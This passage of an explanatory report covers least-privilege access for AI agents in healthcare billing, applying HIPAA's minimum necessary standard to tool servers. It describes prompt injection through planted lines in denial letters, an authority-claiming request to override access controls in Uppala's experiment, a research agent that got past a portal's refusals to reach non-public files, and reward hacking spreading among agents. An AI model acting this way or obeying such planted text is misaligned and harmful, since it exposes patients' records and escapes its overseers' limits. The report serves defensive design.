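# Least-privilege access for AI agents in healthcare operations: limiting what tool servers expose

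## Agents, tool servers and the data they can reach

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. In hospitals, clinics and health insurers, those tools open files, search mailboxes and query billing or scheduling systems, so an agent is useful there only if it can access patient information. Least-privilege access means limiting that access to what the current task requires. The principle is about fifty years old in computer security. US health privacy law has a similar rule, the minimum necessary standard, which limits most uses of patient information to what is necessary for their purpose.

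The model reaches data only through a separate program called a tool server. The server offers operations such as "read file" or "look up claim" and runs them with its own credentials or a user's. Many agents find and call these operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

A hypothetical clinic has 40,000 patients and 1,200 open denials, which are claims that an insurer has refused to pay and the clinic can still contest. Its billing office uses an AI agent to draft appeals. A clerk asks the agent to draft one for a lower-back MRI claim. The insurer refused to pay because it saw no record that the patient had tried physical therapy first. The agent needs the denial letter, the clinical notes relevant to physical therapy, the claim's current status, and somewhere to save the draft. It does not need to send anything, since the clerk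 will read the draft and send it herself.

The clinic keeps its billing paperwork on a shared drive, with scans and correspondence for all 40,000 patients. A tool server that can read the drive gives the agent access to all of these files, even though the appeal concerns only one patient. Restricting the server to the open denials would limit access to the files of at most 1,200 patients, or 3 percent of the total, but that could still include up to 1,199 patients whose files the appeal doesn't require.

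### One call, from request to result

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf. In its example, a user asks for mentions of an event in recent email to be found, summarized and saved to a text file, and the model calls tools to search email, retrieve messages and write to local storage. The clerk's request works the same way.

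She types it into a host application, the program on her screen. The application assembles the model's context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output: her request, the clinic's standing instructions, and a list of the tools the server offers, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model then produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A component of the host application called the client wraps that text in a message and sends it to the tool server. For the denial letter, the core of the message might look like this:

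```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"read_file",
           "arguments":{"path":"Denials/claim-0417/letter.pdf"}}}
```

The format follows a sample search request that the Model Context Protocol project published with the release candidate for its July 2026 revision. The server turns the message into an ordinary file operation and presents its own credentials to the shared drive. The drive checks whether the server's account may read the file and, if so, returns it. The server passes the text to the client, the host application adds it to the context, and the model runs again. The model may then generate further calls, such as one for the notes and another for the claim's status, until the context contains enough information to write the draft.

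The message contains the file's path but not the reason for the request. Under the July revision, each request also carries the protocol version and the client's name and version, and HTTP headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway can route the call without reading the message body. None of these fields identifies the claim the clerk is working on. Unless someone has put the claim number in the server's configuration or the credential, the server cannot distinguish a request that serves this appeal from one that doesn't.

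Whatever a tool call returns stays available to the model in later steps. The model can copy it into the draft or into the arguments of another call. The protocol's maintainers recommend passing identifiers between calls this way. For example, a server returns a shopping-basket number, and the model supplies that number when it adds an item. The model can pass patient and claim numbers in the same way. This is convenient, but it lets the model choose which patient the next call is about, and a server that accepts any valid number will return any patient's data. Filtering the finished draft is too late to prevent this, because the text has already left the file store and, if an outside company hosts the model, the clinic.

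### What sets the outer limit

Even if the model behaves perfectly and tries to read only the letter and a few notes, the server's account can still open any of the other files on the drive. A well-behaved agent can also end up reading parts of those files. If it looks for the notes by searching the drive for a common surname, the server returns matching passages from the files of everyone with that name, and they all enter the context. The server's credentials, and any checks it applies before using them, determine how much data the model can reach, while the model's behavior affects only how much of that data it reads.

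What data an agent can reach depends on how well the access checks work. In June 2026 an OpenAI research agent studying public spending on medicines in Australia met repeated refusals from a government statistics portal and found another way in, though nobody had told it to break in. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency that runs the portal, wrote records to an internal server. A flawed restriction limits an agent less than its configuration suggests, and an agent may find the flaw simply by persisting with its task.

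The classic statement of least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an attack without anyone having to predict which it will be. A developer can work out the necessary privileges for conventional software once, because the program does a fixed range of things. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed range. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else in the project. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an open research problem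 to work out those permissions from a sentence of English while untrusted text is in the context. They note that clearing the context and starting again is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Billing looks like an easier case than theirs. Appeals arrive one at a time, each with a claim number, and drafting one patient's appeal rarely requires anything from another's. The clinic can start every appeal with an empty context and use the claim number to look up the permitted files, rather than asking a model to infer which files are permitted.

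A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which customers could not write to. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and it could. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's to do something the user's did not allow.

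A tool server with a department-wide account is in much the same position. If a clerk who handles only orthopedic claims asks the agent for a cardiology file, the drive checks the server's account, which has access, and releases the file.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The appeals agent reads letters and attachments from outside the clinic, and any of them could contain a line telling it to gather other patients' records and add them to the draft. The agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a genuine denial letter includes instructions on where to send the appeal, by what date, and with which documents. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents in general need to pick up new instructions as they work, if only to learn how to use a tool from its documentation. They distinguish harmful injection from useful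 adjustment by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Origin helps little with a tampered letter, because the real and planted instructions arrive in the same file. But a server can act on how far the task changes, because a request for a second patient's records falls outside a one-patient scope whoever prompted it. The planted line could still spoil this patient's draft, which is one reason for the clerk to read the draft.

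An outsider who uses injection against an agent with broad credentials can act through the clinic's own account. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, treats an agent with excessive permissions in the electronic health record as functionally equivalent to a compromised insider, according to a summary of its guidance by Imprivata (2026), which sells access-management products to hospitals.

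### Agents in healthcare administration in late 2026

The appeals agent is invented, but the kind of work it does is common. Brinsa's list of jobs that hospitals are now giving to agents includes scheduling appointments, starting prior authorizations (insurers' advance approvals of treatments), managing patient flow and supporting discharge planning. Most of these jobs involve several systems. A prior authorization, for example, involves the health record, the insurer's process and supporting documents.

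For *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, a survey Imprivata published on September 15, 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne polled 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28 percent said their organization had already deployed agentic AI, 44 percent were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21 percent expected to deploy it within a year. Pennic's *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (2026) reports that respondents said agents were used in 37 percent of operational workflows and 33 percent of clinical ones, and expected those shares to rise to 46 and 41 percent within 12 to 18 months.

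Seventy-two percent of respondents said that AI tools or agents at least occasionally go live in their organization without formal IT approval. Bettelheim (2026) brought the figure to a wider audience in *Health care's emerging risk*, an October report for Axios, along with warnings that agents with broad access to health records, billing and messaging systems could remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders.

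Brinsa notes that this number does not mean that 72 percent of deployments lack approval or that every unapproved tool is an agent, and that it does not link any of them to an incident. He also found nothing in the report on recruitment, response rate, weighting or question wording. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the findings. In March 2026 it launched Agentic Identity Management, a product for controlling what AI agents can access in healthcare (Imprivata, 2026), and the survey report ends with a product pitch.

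Among organizations where a chief AI officer oversees AI strategy, 73 percent reported unapproved deployment, compared with 54 percent under a chief information officer and 44 percent under a chief information security officer. These shares are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 72 percent unless nearly all the organizations are in the first group or the published accounts leave out groups with higher shares. Neither TechTarget nor Brinsa explains how the figures fit together.

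Other surveys suggest that the basic finding isn't just a result of the questions Imprivata asked. In January, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that 40 percent of the healthcare professionals and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work, and that nearly 20 percent had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 70 percent of 151 leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. The questions and respondents differed, so the percentages can't be combined into a single rate, but they make it hard to believe that approval processes catch everything.

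It is much less certain how many of these tools are agents in the sense used here. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of agentic AI in healthcare, describes the term's meaning as contested across the field and notes that vendors apply it to tightly constrained systems that depend on human oversight. Some of the 28 percent with agents "in production" may be running something closer to a scripted assistant.

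Brinsa reports that 35 percent of the surveyed organizations run agents in clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, and another 46 percent mix delegated identities with service accounts, accounts that belong to software. So in 81 percent of the organizations, at least some agents work with access originally set for a person. Only 17 percent of respondents thought their existing approach to identity would work without changes, yet 86 percent were confident that they could fully control what agents do.

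Access also tends to outlast the reason for it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes health systems accumulating duplicate agents across departments and vendors, with tool permissions that persist beyond the original use. The same problem arose with a much simpler program in September 2024, when an Otter note-taking bot joined a virtual meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital through a former colleague's calendar. No one had removed the physician from the recurring invitation when he left fifteen months earlier, so the bot could join without any attack. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

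## What the minimum necessary standard asks of an agent

In the United States, a clinic that gives an agent more patient information than its task requires can violate federal privacy law even if none of it leaks. The law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Privacy Rule, one of several regulations the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued under HIPAA, governs who may see patient information and for what purpose. It applies to covered entities and their business associates (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Covered entities are health insurers, most health care providers, and the clearinghouses that convert claims from one format to another. Business associates are contractors that handle patient information for covered entities. The rule's term for individually identifiable health information is protected health information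 (PHI).

Two sections of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations set out the minimum necessary standard. Section 164.502(b) requires an organization to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for its purpose. Section 164.514(d) lists the steps a covered entity must take to comply. The duty applies when an organization uses PHI internally, discloses it to someone outside, or requests it from another organization. A single appeal can involve all three. The agent reads notes on the clinic's drive, which is a use. The clerk sends the finished appeal to the insurer, which is a disclosure. If the patient saw an outside physical therapist, the clinic may also have to request that therapist's notes.

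### From job duties to permitted data

Under HHS's 2002 guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the clinic's policies on internal uses of PHI must identify the people or classes of people who need PHI to do their work, the categories of PHI they need, and the conditions on their access. The hypothetical clinic's policy might let billing clerks who handle denials see denial letters, claim records and supporting clinical notes, but only for patients with an open denial. The clinic must then make reasonable efforts to keep the clerks within those limits. A written policy isn't enough if the shared drive lets every clerk open all 40,000 patients' files.

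HHS does not require case-by-case review of each use, so a policy that lets clerks open any of the 1,200 open denials could well comply. Such broad access makes more sense for a person who works through the pile over several months than for an agent working only on the MRI appeal, claim 0417. Since the legal test is reasonable effort, a clinic will find a broad setting harder to defend when a narrow one takes almost no effort. This is an inference from the wording, and the guidance does not require clinics to set access claim by claim.

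For routine disclosures and requests, the clinic can write a standard protocol that limits the PHI for each type, and nobody has to review each instance. For all others, it must develop criteria and review each case against them. A billing office's protocol for appealing denied back MRIs could reasonably include the therapy notes for the relevant months and the order for the scan, but not the patient's other history. If an insurer asks for five years of a patient's records while it investigates the clinic's billing, that protocol doesn't apply, and someone has to review the request.

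The agent can collect the documents that a protocol lists, but it is a poor judge of whether the protocol applies, because it would have to rely on the denial letter, which comes from outside the clinic and could contain planted text. The clinic could instead have the server choose the protocol from the denial code in the claims system and refer any denial without a matching code to a person.

A clinic may not use, disclose or request a patient's entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. If a job requires the entire record, HHS expects the clinic's policies to say so explicitly and give the reason. Its example is a hospital that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the whole record as needed. It is hard to think of a similar reason for an appeal about one MRI. But a developer might naturally give the appeals agent an operation that returns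 the whole chart, such as "get patient chart". The clinic then uses an entire medical record every time the model calls that operation, whether or not anyone has written down why.

HHS lets a clinic rely on the requester's judgment about how much PHI is necessary, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The requester must be a public official, another covered entity, a researcher with the right board documentation, or a professional who works for the clinic or one of its business associates. An insurer is a covered entity, so when its denial letter asks for physical therapy notes, the clinic may treat that request as the minimum necessary, although it can still decide to send less.

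The clinic can't rely in this way on an agent's request to a tool server. The agent is not a professional, and when it reads the clinic's own files, the clinic is using PHI rather than disclosing it. A model-generated statement that it needs the cardiology notes gives the clinic no legal basis for releasing them.

### The exceptions

According to the same guidance, the standard does not apply to:

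- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one;
- disclosures to the patient whose information it is;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorized;
- uses and disclosures that an organization needs to make to comply with HIPAA's Administrative Simplification Rules, which include its standards for electronic transactions;
- disclosures to HHS that the Privacy Rule requires for enforcement;
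- uses and disclosures that other laws require.

The treatment exception is narrower than people tend to remember. It covers disclosures to providers and requests by providers, so a family doctor can send a surgeon the full chart. It does not cover internal uses. A doctor can open a chart in her own hospital because the hospital's role-based policy gives her access, and the same is true of an agent that works under her login. If someone gives that agent billing work, the hospital's justification for the doctor's access to the whole record does not extend to the new task.

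According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (2025), "treatment" includes coordinating and managing care as well as examining patients and prescribing. In August 2025 HHS confirmed that providers may disclose PHI for treatment to value-based care arrangements, in which insurers pay for patients' results rather than for each service. The exception may therefore cover an agent that sends records from one practice to another to arrange a referral.

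The appeals agent can't rely on the exemption for treatment, because its work counts as payment. The Privacy Rule's definition of payment includes a provider's efforts to obtain reimbursement, and lists claims management and reviews of medical necessity. The purpose of an appeal is to get the clinic paid, even though it quotes clinical notes and explains why the patient needed the scan. The minimum necessary standard therefore applies to the files the agent reads for the appeal and to the documents the clerk sends.

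A clinic would gain little by asking each patient to authorize the use of their records in an appeal, although this would avoid the standard. HIPAA doesn't require authorization for payment, so the forms would be extra paperwork. A valid authorization must also describe the information specifically, so the clinic would still have to limit the agent to what the form described.

### Whether software counts as a person

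The instruction to identify "persons or classes of persons" who need access refers to an organization's workforce. HIPAA's regulations define the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons whose work the organization directly controls. They define a person as a human being, a company or another legal entity. An AI agent is none of these, and HHS's guidance on the standard, last reviewed in July 2013, does not mention software. The instruction can therefore be read in two ways.

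On the first reading, the agent is the clerk's tool and, like a spreadsheet program, needs no role of its own. The clerk's entry in the policy determines what it may read. This reading is closest to the text, but the clinic set the clerk's access with a human in mind. A clerk with access to 1,200 denials opens perhaps a few dozen in a day, while an agent could search them all in minutes. The first reading also assumes that the agent has the clerk's access, which isn't so when the tool server uses a department-wide account.

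On the second reading, the clinic should treat the agent as a class of its own, with its own categories of PHI and its own conditions. The best support for this comes from another HIPAA regulation, the Security Rule, which requires systems holding electronic PHI to admit only "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. An organization that has to decide what rights to give a program needs a basis for deciding, and the minimum necessary standard is the obvious one. But the same phrase can support the opposite conclusion. HHS issued the Security Rule in February 2003, six months after it revised the Privacy Rule, and included software only in the Security Rule. This may mean that it saw no need for programs to have roles under the Privacy Rule.

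The second reading is better policy, but the first fits the text slightly better. The choice makes little practical difference, because the general duty in section 164.502(b) doesn't refer to classes of persons. It limits each use of PHI to what the purpose requires, so a clinic whose agent loads fifty patients' files to write one appeal has a compliance problem under either reading. The clinic can satisfy both readings by giving the agent its own entry, narrower than the clerk's.

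### Companies that run the model

If an outside company hosts the model, the clinic discloses PHI to that company whenever a tool result enters the context. If the clinic runs the model on its own hardware, it discloses nothing, and only the rules on internal use apply.

A company that hosts a model for a clinic and receives PHI in doing so is generally a business associate. Until 2013, the minimum necessary standard applied to such companies mainly through their contracts. HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) made it a direct legal duty, and section 164.502(b) now explicitly covers business associates. The company must limit the PHI it uses and discloses, as well as what it requests from the clinic. If a vendor's product needs one folder but its installation guide calls for access to the entire shared drive, the vendor may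 be in breach even if the agent has not yet read any files.

*PPR Final Omnibus Privacy Rule Analysis*, Peel's summary of the 2013 changes for the advocacy group Patient Privacy Rights, notes that a vendor that meets the regulatory definition of a business associate is one even without a contract, and is liable for civil penalties. The clinic still needs the contract, because it commits a violation if it gives PHI to a business associate without one.

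The clinic keeps its own duty alongside the vendor's. Section 164.514(d), which sets out steps for identifying roles and writing protocols, still refers only to covered entities, and HHS expects the contract to keep the vendor's conduct consistent with the clinic's policies. The clinic therefore has to decide what information an appeal requires before the vendor can configure the agent, and a clinic that simply accepts the default settings has skipped that step.

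### The Security Rule and its delayed revision

The Privacy Rule determines which PHI an agent may have. The Security Rule requires organizations to enforce such limits in their electronic systems. Under section 164.312, a clinic must restrict access to the people and programs it has approved, and give each user a unique name or number. It must also have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain PHI. These requirements matter for agents because clinics tend to connect them through staff accounts. If the appeals agent logs in as the clerk, and the log lists sixty files opened under her name on Tuesday morning, an auditor can't tell which of them she opened herself.

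HHS proposed an extensive revision of the Security Rule on January 6, 2025. According to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026), the proposal would explicitly cover AI systems that handle patient data. HHS had expected to finish the revision in May 2026. It now projects July 2027 and has reclassified the revision as a long-term action, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

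Lawyers who follow the project don't think HHS has abandoned it. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) describes a final rule in some form as likely, despite strong industry opposition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will keep only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most. The statute does not allow HHS to require compliance sooner than 180 days after it adopts a change (HHS, 2002), so even if HHS adopts the rule on schedule in July 2027, it could not require compliance before January 2028.

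A clinic has no reason to wait for the revision before restricting its agents. The current rule has covered software programs since 2003, and an agent that connects through a tool server is a software program.

### Records with stricter protection

Some files on the clinic's drive, such as psychotherapy notes, may have more protection than the minimum necessary standard gives them. Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's own notes on what a patient said in counseling. According to the Congressional Research Service, providers store them separately and generally need the patient's written authorization to use or disclose them. There are a few exceptions, such as the therapist's own use of the notes for treatment, but none for payment. Diagnoses, prescriptions, treatment plans and session times don't count as psychotherapy notes, even when they concern mental health. Since the notes have to be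 stored separately, a clinic can keep them away from an agent by leaving their location out of the agent's scope.

Records of treatment for substance use disorders are harder to exclude. 42 CFR Part 2 protects those from federally assisted treatment programs, in addition to HIPAA. Kaufman & Canoles' *Updated HIPAA Privacy Notices Required* describes how HHS has been bringing the two sets of rules closer together. HHS issued a final rule in February 2024, and organizations had until February 16, 2026 to comply, according to HIPAA Journal. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* notes that parts of the rule apply to every covered entity, because many receive such records from treatment programs.

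Under the 2024 rule, a patient can give one written consent for all future uses for treatment, payment and health care operations. A clinic that receives records under that consent can mostly handle them as HIPAA allows and doesn't have to store them separately. However, nobody may use them in legal proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a court order. Part 2 itself also limits each disclosure to the information necessary for its purpose.

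Permission to store the records together is convenient for staff, but it means that a tool server may be unable to tell addiction treatment records from the rest. Some patients with chronic back pain also receive treatment for opioid addiction. In the MRI appeal, an agent that searches such a patient's file for "back pain" could find the addiction program's intake summary along with the physical therapy notes and quote both in a letter to the insurer. The consent might cover that disclosure, but it isn't necessary for the appeal. To prevent it, the clinic has to label these records when they arrive or restrict the agent to a list of permitted document types.

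### The November 2026 Privacy Rule

HHS published its first major revision of the Privacy Rule in several years on November 19, 2026. The revision takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in December. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities then have 180 days to comply. That period ends on Sunday, July 18, and *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as Monday, July 19, 2027. Much of the rule concerns patients' access to their own records, which clinics will have to provide within 15 days instead of 30.

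The most important question for agents is what HHS did with its January 2021 proposal to add an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management, such as arranging a patient's follow-up care or helping someone with diabetes keep appointments. The exception would apply only to work on individual patients, not to programs for whole populations. It would cover disclosures to health insurers and providers, and requests by them, but not internal uses. Insurers would gain the most, since providers already have the treatment exception.

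HHS also proposed to let covered entities disclose PHI to social services agencies and community organizations for the same kind of work. California Hospital Association's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2021) lists this permission, in section 164.506(c)(6), separately from the exception, in section 164.502(b)(2). Gayed reports that HHS adopted the permission. That doesn't establish that it adopted the exception too, because a clinic permitted to disclose PHI may still have to limit the disclosure to the minimum necessary.

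Predictions made before the final rule was published can't confirm the exception either. In July 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine listed the exception among the changes that the rule might contain. But the same article suggested that HHS would leave the shorter deadline for patients' access requests to a separate rule, and HHS included it in this one. An organization should assume that the standard still applies to care coordination until it has confirmed the exception in the amended text of section 164.502(b)(2).

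The care coordination exception matters most to insurers. An insurer might use an agent to collect records from clinics so that its case managers can follow up with patients after surgery. With the exception, the agent could request a patient's records without first reducing the request to the minimum. Without it, the insurer needs a protocol for those requests. Either way, the insurer would have to limit which employees and programs could use the records it received. The exception does not affect the appeals agent, because contesting a denial counts as payment, not care coordination.

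Pennic reports that organizations will have extra time under the new rule to modify qualifying contracts with business associates. A clinic that is rewriting those contracts anyway can add limits on what each vendor's agent may access.

### Data minimization in Europe

The European Union's equivalent principle is data minimization, in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The principle has no exception for treatment, and it applies to all personal data, so it covers the names of clinic staff in an email as well as the patient's diagnosis. Article 25 also requires systems, by default, to process only the data that each specific purpose requires and to limit access to the data in the same way. A European hospital that gave an agent access to a whole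 drive and relied on staff to narrow it later would struggle to meet that requirement. HIPAA has no such provision on defaults, but a US clinic could reasonably adopt one voluntarily.

### Settings for the appeals agent

The table applies the US requirements to claim 0417, the denied MRI. Some settings, such as the limit to a single claim, are probably stricter than the law requires.

| Legal element | Setting for claim 0417 |
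|---|---|
| Who needs access | The appeals agent has its own entry in the clinic's policy, narrower than the billing clerks' |
| Categories of PHI | Denial letter, relevant physical therapy notes, current claim status |
| Conditions on access | Access begins when a clerk starts the appeal and ends when she closes it |
| Routine disclosures | A protocol for this denial code lists the documents that may go to the insurer; the clerk checks and sends them |
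| Non-routine disclosures and requests | The server refuses, and a person reviews the case |
| Entire medical record | Unavailable, since the clinic has no written justification for it |
| Psychotherapy notes and Part 2 records | Outside the scope |
| Security Rule | The agent has its own account, and the server logs each call with the claim number |

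## Instructions to the model compared with enforcement by the server

A clinic could take a few minutes to write most of the settings for claim 0417 into the appeals agent's standing instructions, telling it to read only this patient's denial letter, therapy notes and claim status. The agent would probably comply most of the time. Setting up the tool server to refuse everything else takes longer, but that limit doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

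### Six places to put a limit

A request passes through several components on its way from the model to the shared drive, and the clinic can put a limit at any of them. The clinic can also add a proxy, a separate program that sits in front of the server and inspects every message.

| Where the limit is | Example for claim 0417 | Who or what could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions tell the agent to read only this patient's files | The model, by mistake or because of a planted instruction; anyone who can edit the prompt |
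| Client | The host application blocks some tools or asks the clerk to confirm a call | Anyone who controls the clerk's computer or connects with a different client; a clerk who confirms without reading |
| List of tools | The server leaves "search drive" off the list it sends | Any caller that names the tool anyway, unless the server also checks calls |
| Server or proxy | The server refuses any file that doesn't belong to the claim | An administrator who changes the rules; an attacker who finds a flaw in the checks or a route around the proxy |
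| Credential | The drive accepts the server's token only for open denials | Whoever issues the tokens; a server that also holds a broader one |
| Operating system | The server runs under an account that can read one folder | The machine's administrator; an attacker who finds a flaw in the operating system |

The model can break a limit in its instructions just by making a mistake. Limits in the client are firmer, because ordinary program code applies them, but they cover only the requests that come through that client. If the clinic later connects a second agent to the same server, it has to set the limits again in that agent's client.

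Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a model is a poor way to enforce access rules even when it is usually right. If it correctly denies 99 percent of unauthorized requests, an attacker can still search systematically for the 1 percent that get through. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software always enforces a rule, but nobody can prove this of a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues note that robust systems instead use deterministic checks, which always give the same answer to the same request, at several levels.

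The lower levels are harder for an agent to get around, but their rules are cruder. File permissions in an operating system specify which account may open which file, but they can't include a condition such as "only while this appeal is open." Agents that operate a web browser raise a similar difficulty, because a rule about individual clicks and keystrokes would make no sense. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, instead applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce.

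For the appeals agent, the tool server is the best place for detailed rules, because each call it receives specifies an operation and a file. The credential and the operating system can set a wider limit, such as the 1,200 open denials, in case the server's checks fail.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

An agent learns which tools exist from a list the server sends to the client, so one way to limit the agent is to shorten the list. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that does this by role. Every tool has a label, such as "payments" or "analytics," and every agent presents a signed token containing its role. A policy file lists the labels each role may use. When the client asks for the list of tools, the proxy returns only the tools with labels permitted for the agent's role.

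Shortening the tool list doesn't stop anyone from calling a tool that isn't on it. A model may guess a hidden tool's name, since many servers use the same obvious names, or read it in text an attacker planted in a denial letter. Someone who has stolen the agent's token can send the call without using a model. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the role and the label again when a call arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object.

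Even both checks together would not be enough for the appeals agent. It can't do its job without "read file," so that tool is always on its list, and every call to it has a permitted label. A call for another patient's letter differs from a legitimate one only in the path, which might contain claim-0582 in place of claim-0417. The server has to check the arguments as well as the tool's name, in steps like these:

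1. It verifies the token that came with the call.
2. It confirms that the appeals agent may use this tool.
3. It takes the claim number from the token, which the clinic's login system issued when the clerk opened the appeal, and not from the message, which the model wrote.
4. It refuses the call if the file doesn't belong to that claim.

### Uppala's experiment

Uppala compared instructions with filtering in an experiment with 507 tools based on real services such as Stripe and GitHub. The test used 200 adversarial requests, each meant to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Fifty asked openly for the forbidden operation, 50 only implied it, 50 claimed special authority, and 50 began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one. In one request, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

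Three models received every request under three conditions. In the first, they received the tools for both the permitted and the forbidden role, 71 to 182 in total, with no guidance about which to use. In the second, they received the same tools and an allowlist, a prompt that named each permitted tool and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool.

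| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates without guidance show how strongly the requests drew the models toward off-limits tools. They don't show that the models disobeyed instructions, because nobody had told them which tools were off limits. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 48 to 68 percent range to models that had explicit instructions.

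The allowlist is the best test of whether models follow instructions, and its effect varied widely between them. It nearly eliminated forbidden calls by Llama but made only a modest difference to Qwen. Requests that claimed authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96 percent of them without guidance and in 22 percent with the allowlist.

The zeros follow from the design because a model choosing from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. As Uppala points out, the result would be the same for any model. The zeros don't measure how well the proxy's code would withstand an attack. Uppala's threat model also excludes a stolen signing key, malicious tool descriptions, and an agent that passes its work to another agent with broader permissions.

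The main experiment probably overstates how often models break the rules, because it forced them to call a tool every time, even though the right response to many requests was to call none and explain why. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With instructions alone, Haiku called no tool in 99 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for Qwen and 13 percent for Llama. The two experiments used different requests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but much of Haiku's 11.5 percent in the main experiment may result from the forced choice. Haiku also completed only 19 percent of 140 legitimate requests under the same conditions as the second experiment, so it may simply tend not to call tools.

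Filtering also changed the models' success rates on legitimate requests. Compared with instructions alone, it raised Llama's rate from 77.9 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 percent. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so the models must have responded differently to the shorter list of tools. A clinic that removes tools from an agent should check that the agent can still complete its tasks.

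None of the three models was close to the best available in late 2026. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small models from 2024, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so their failure rates are a poor estimate for a current agent. The case for filtering doesn't depend on those rates, and filtering adds little delay. In Uppala's single-machine test, the proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list, while a model usually takes at least half a second to respond.

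### How small failure rates add up

Llama's 4 percent is a rate per attempt, so the chance of at least one violation grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a violation and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 50 attempts, that chance is about 87 percent when *p* is 0.04, and just under 40 percent even when *p* is 0.01.

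The 50 attempts are adversarial requests like Uppala's. An ordinary denial letter would cause trouble much less often, but an attacker who can send letters to the clinic can keep trying until one works.

Real attempts are also not fully independent. If 50 letters contain the same planted sentence, the model may follow it in nearly all of them or in hardly any. The chance of at least one violation is therefore lower than the 87 percent that independence would give, but a sentence that works once can expose many patients.

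Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A violation in one appeal can't influence the next in this way if the appeals agent starts each appeal with an empty context and no memory is shared between appeals.

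### Agents that choose more access than they need

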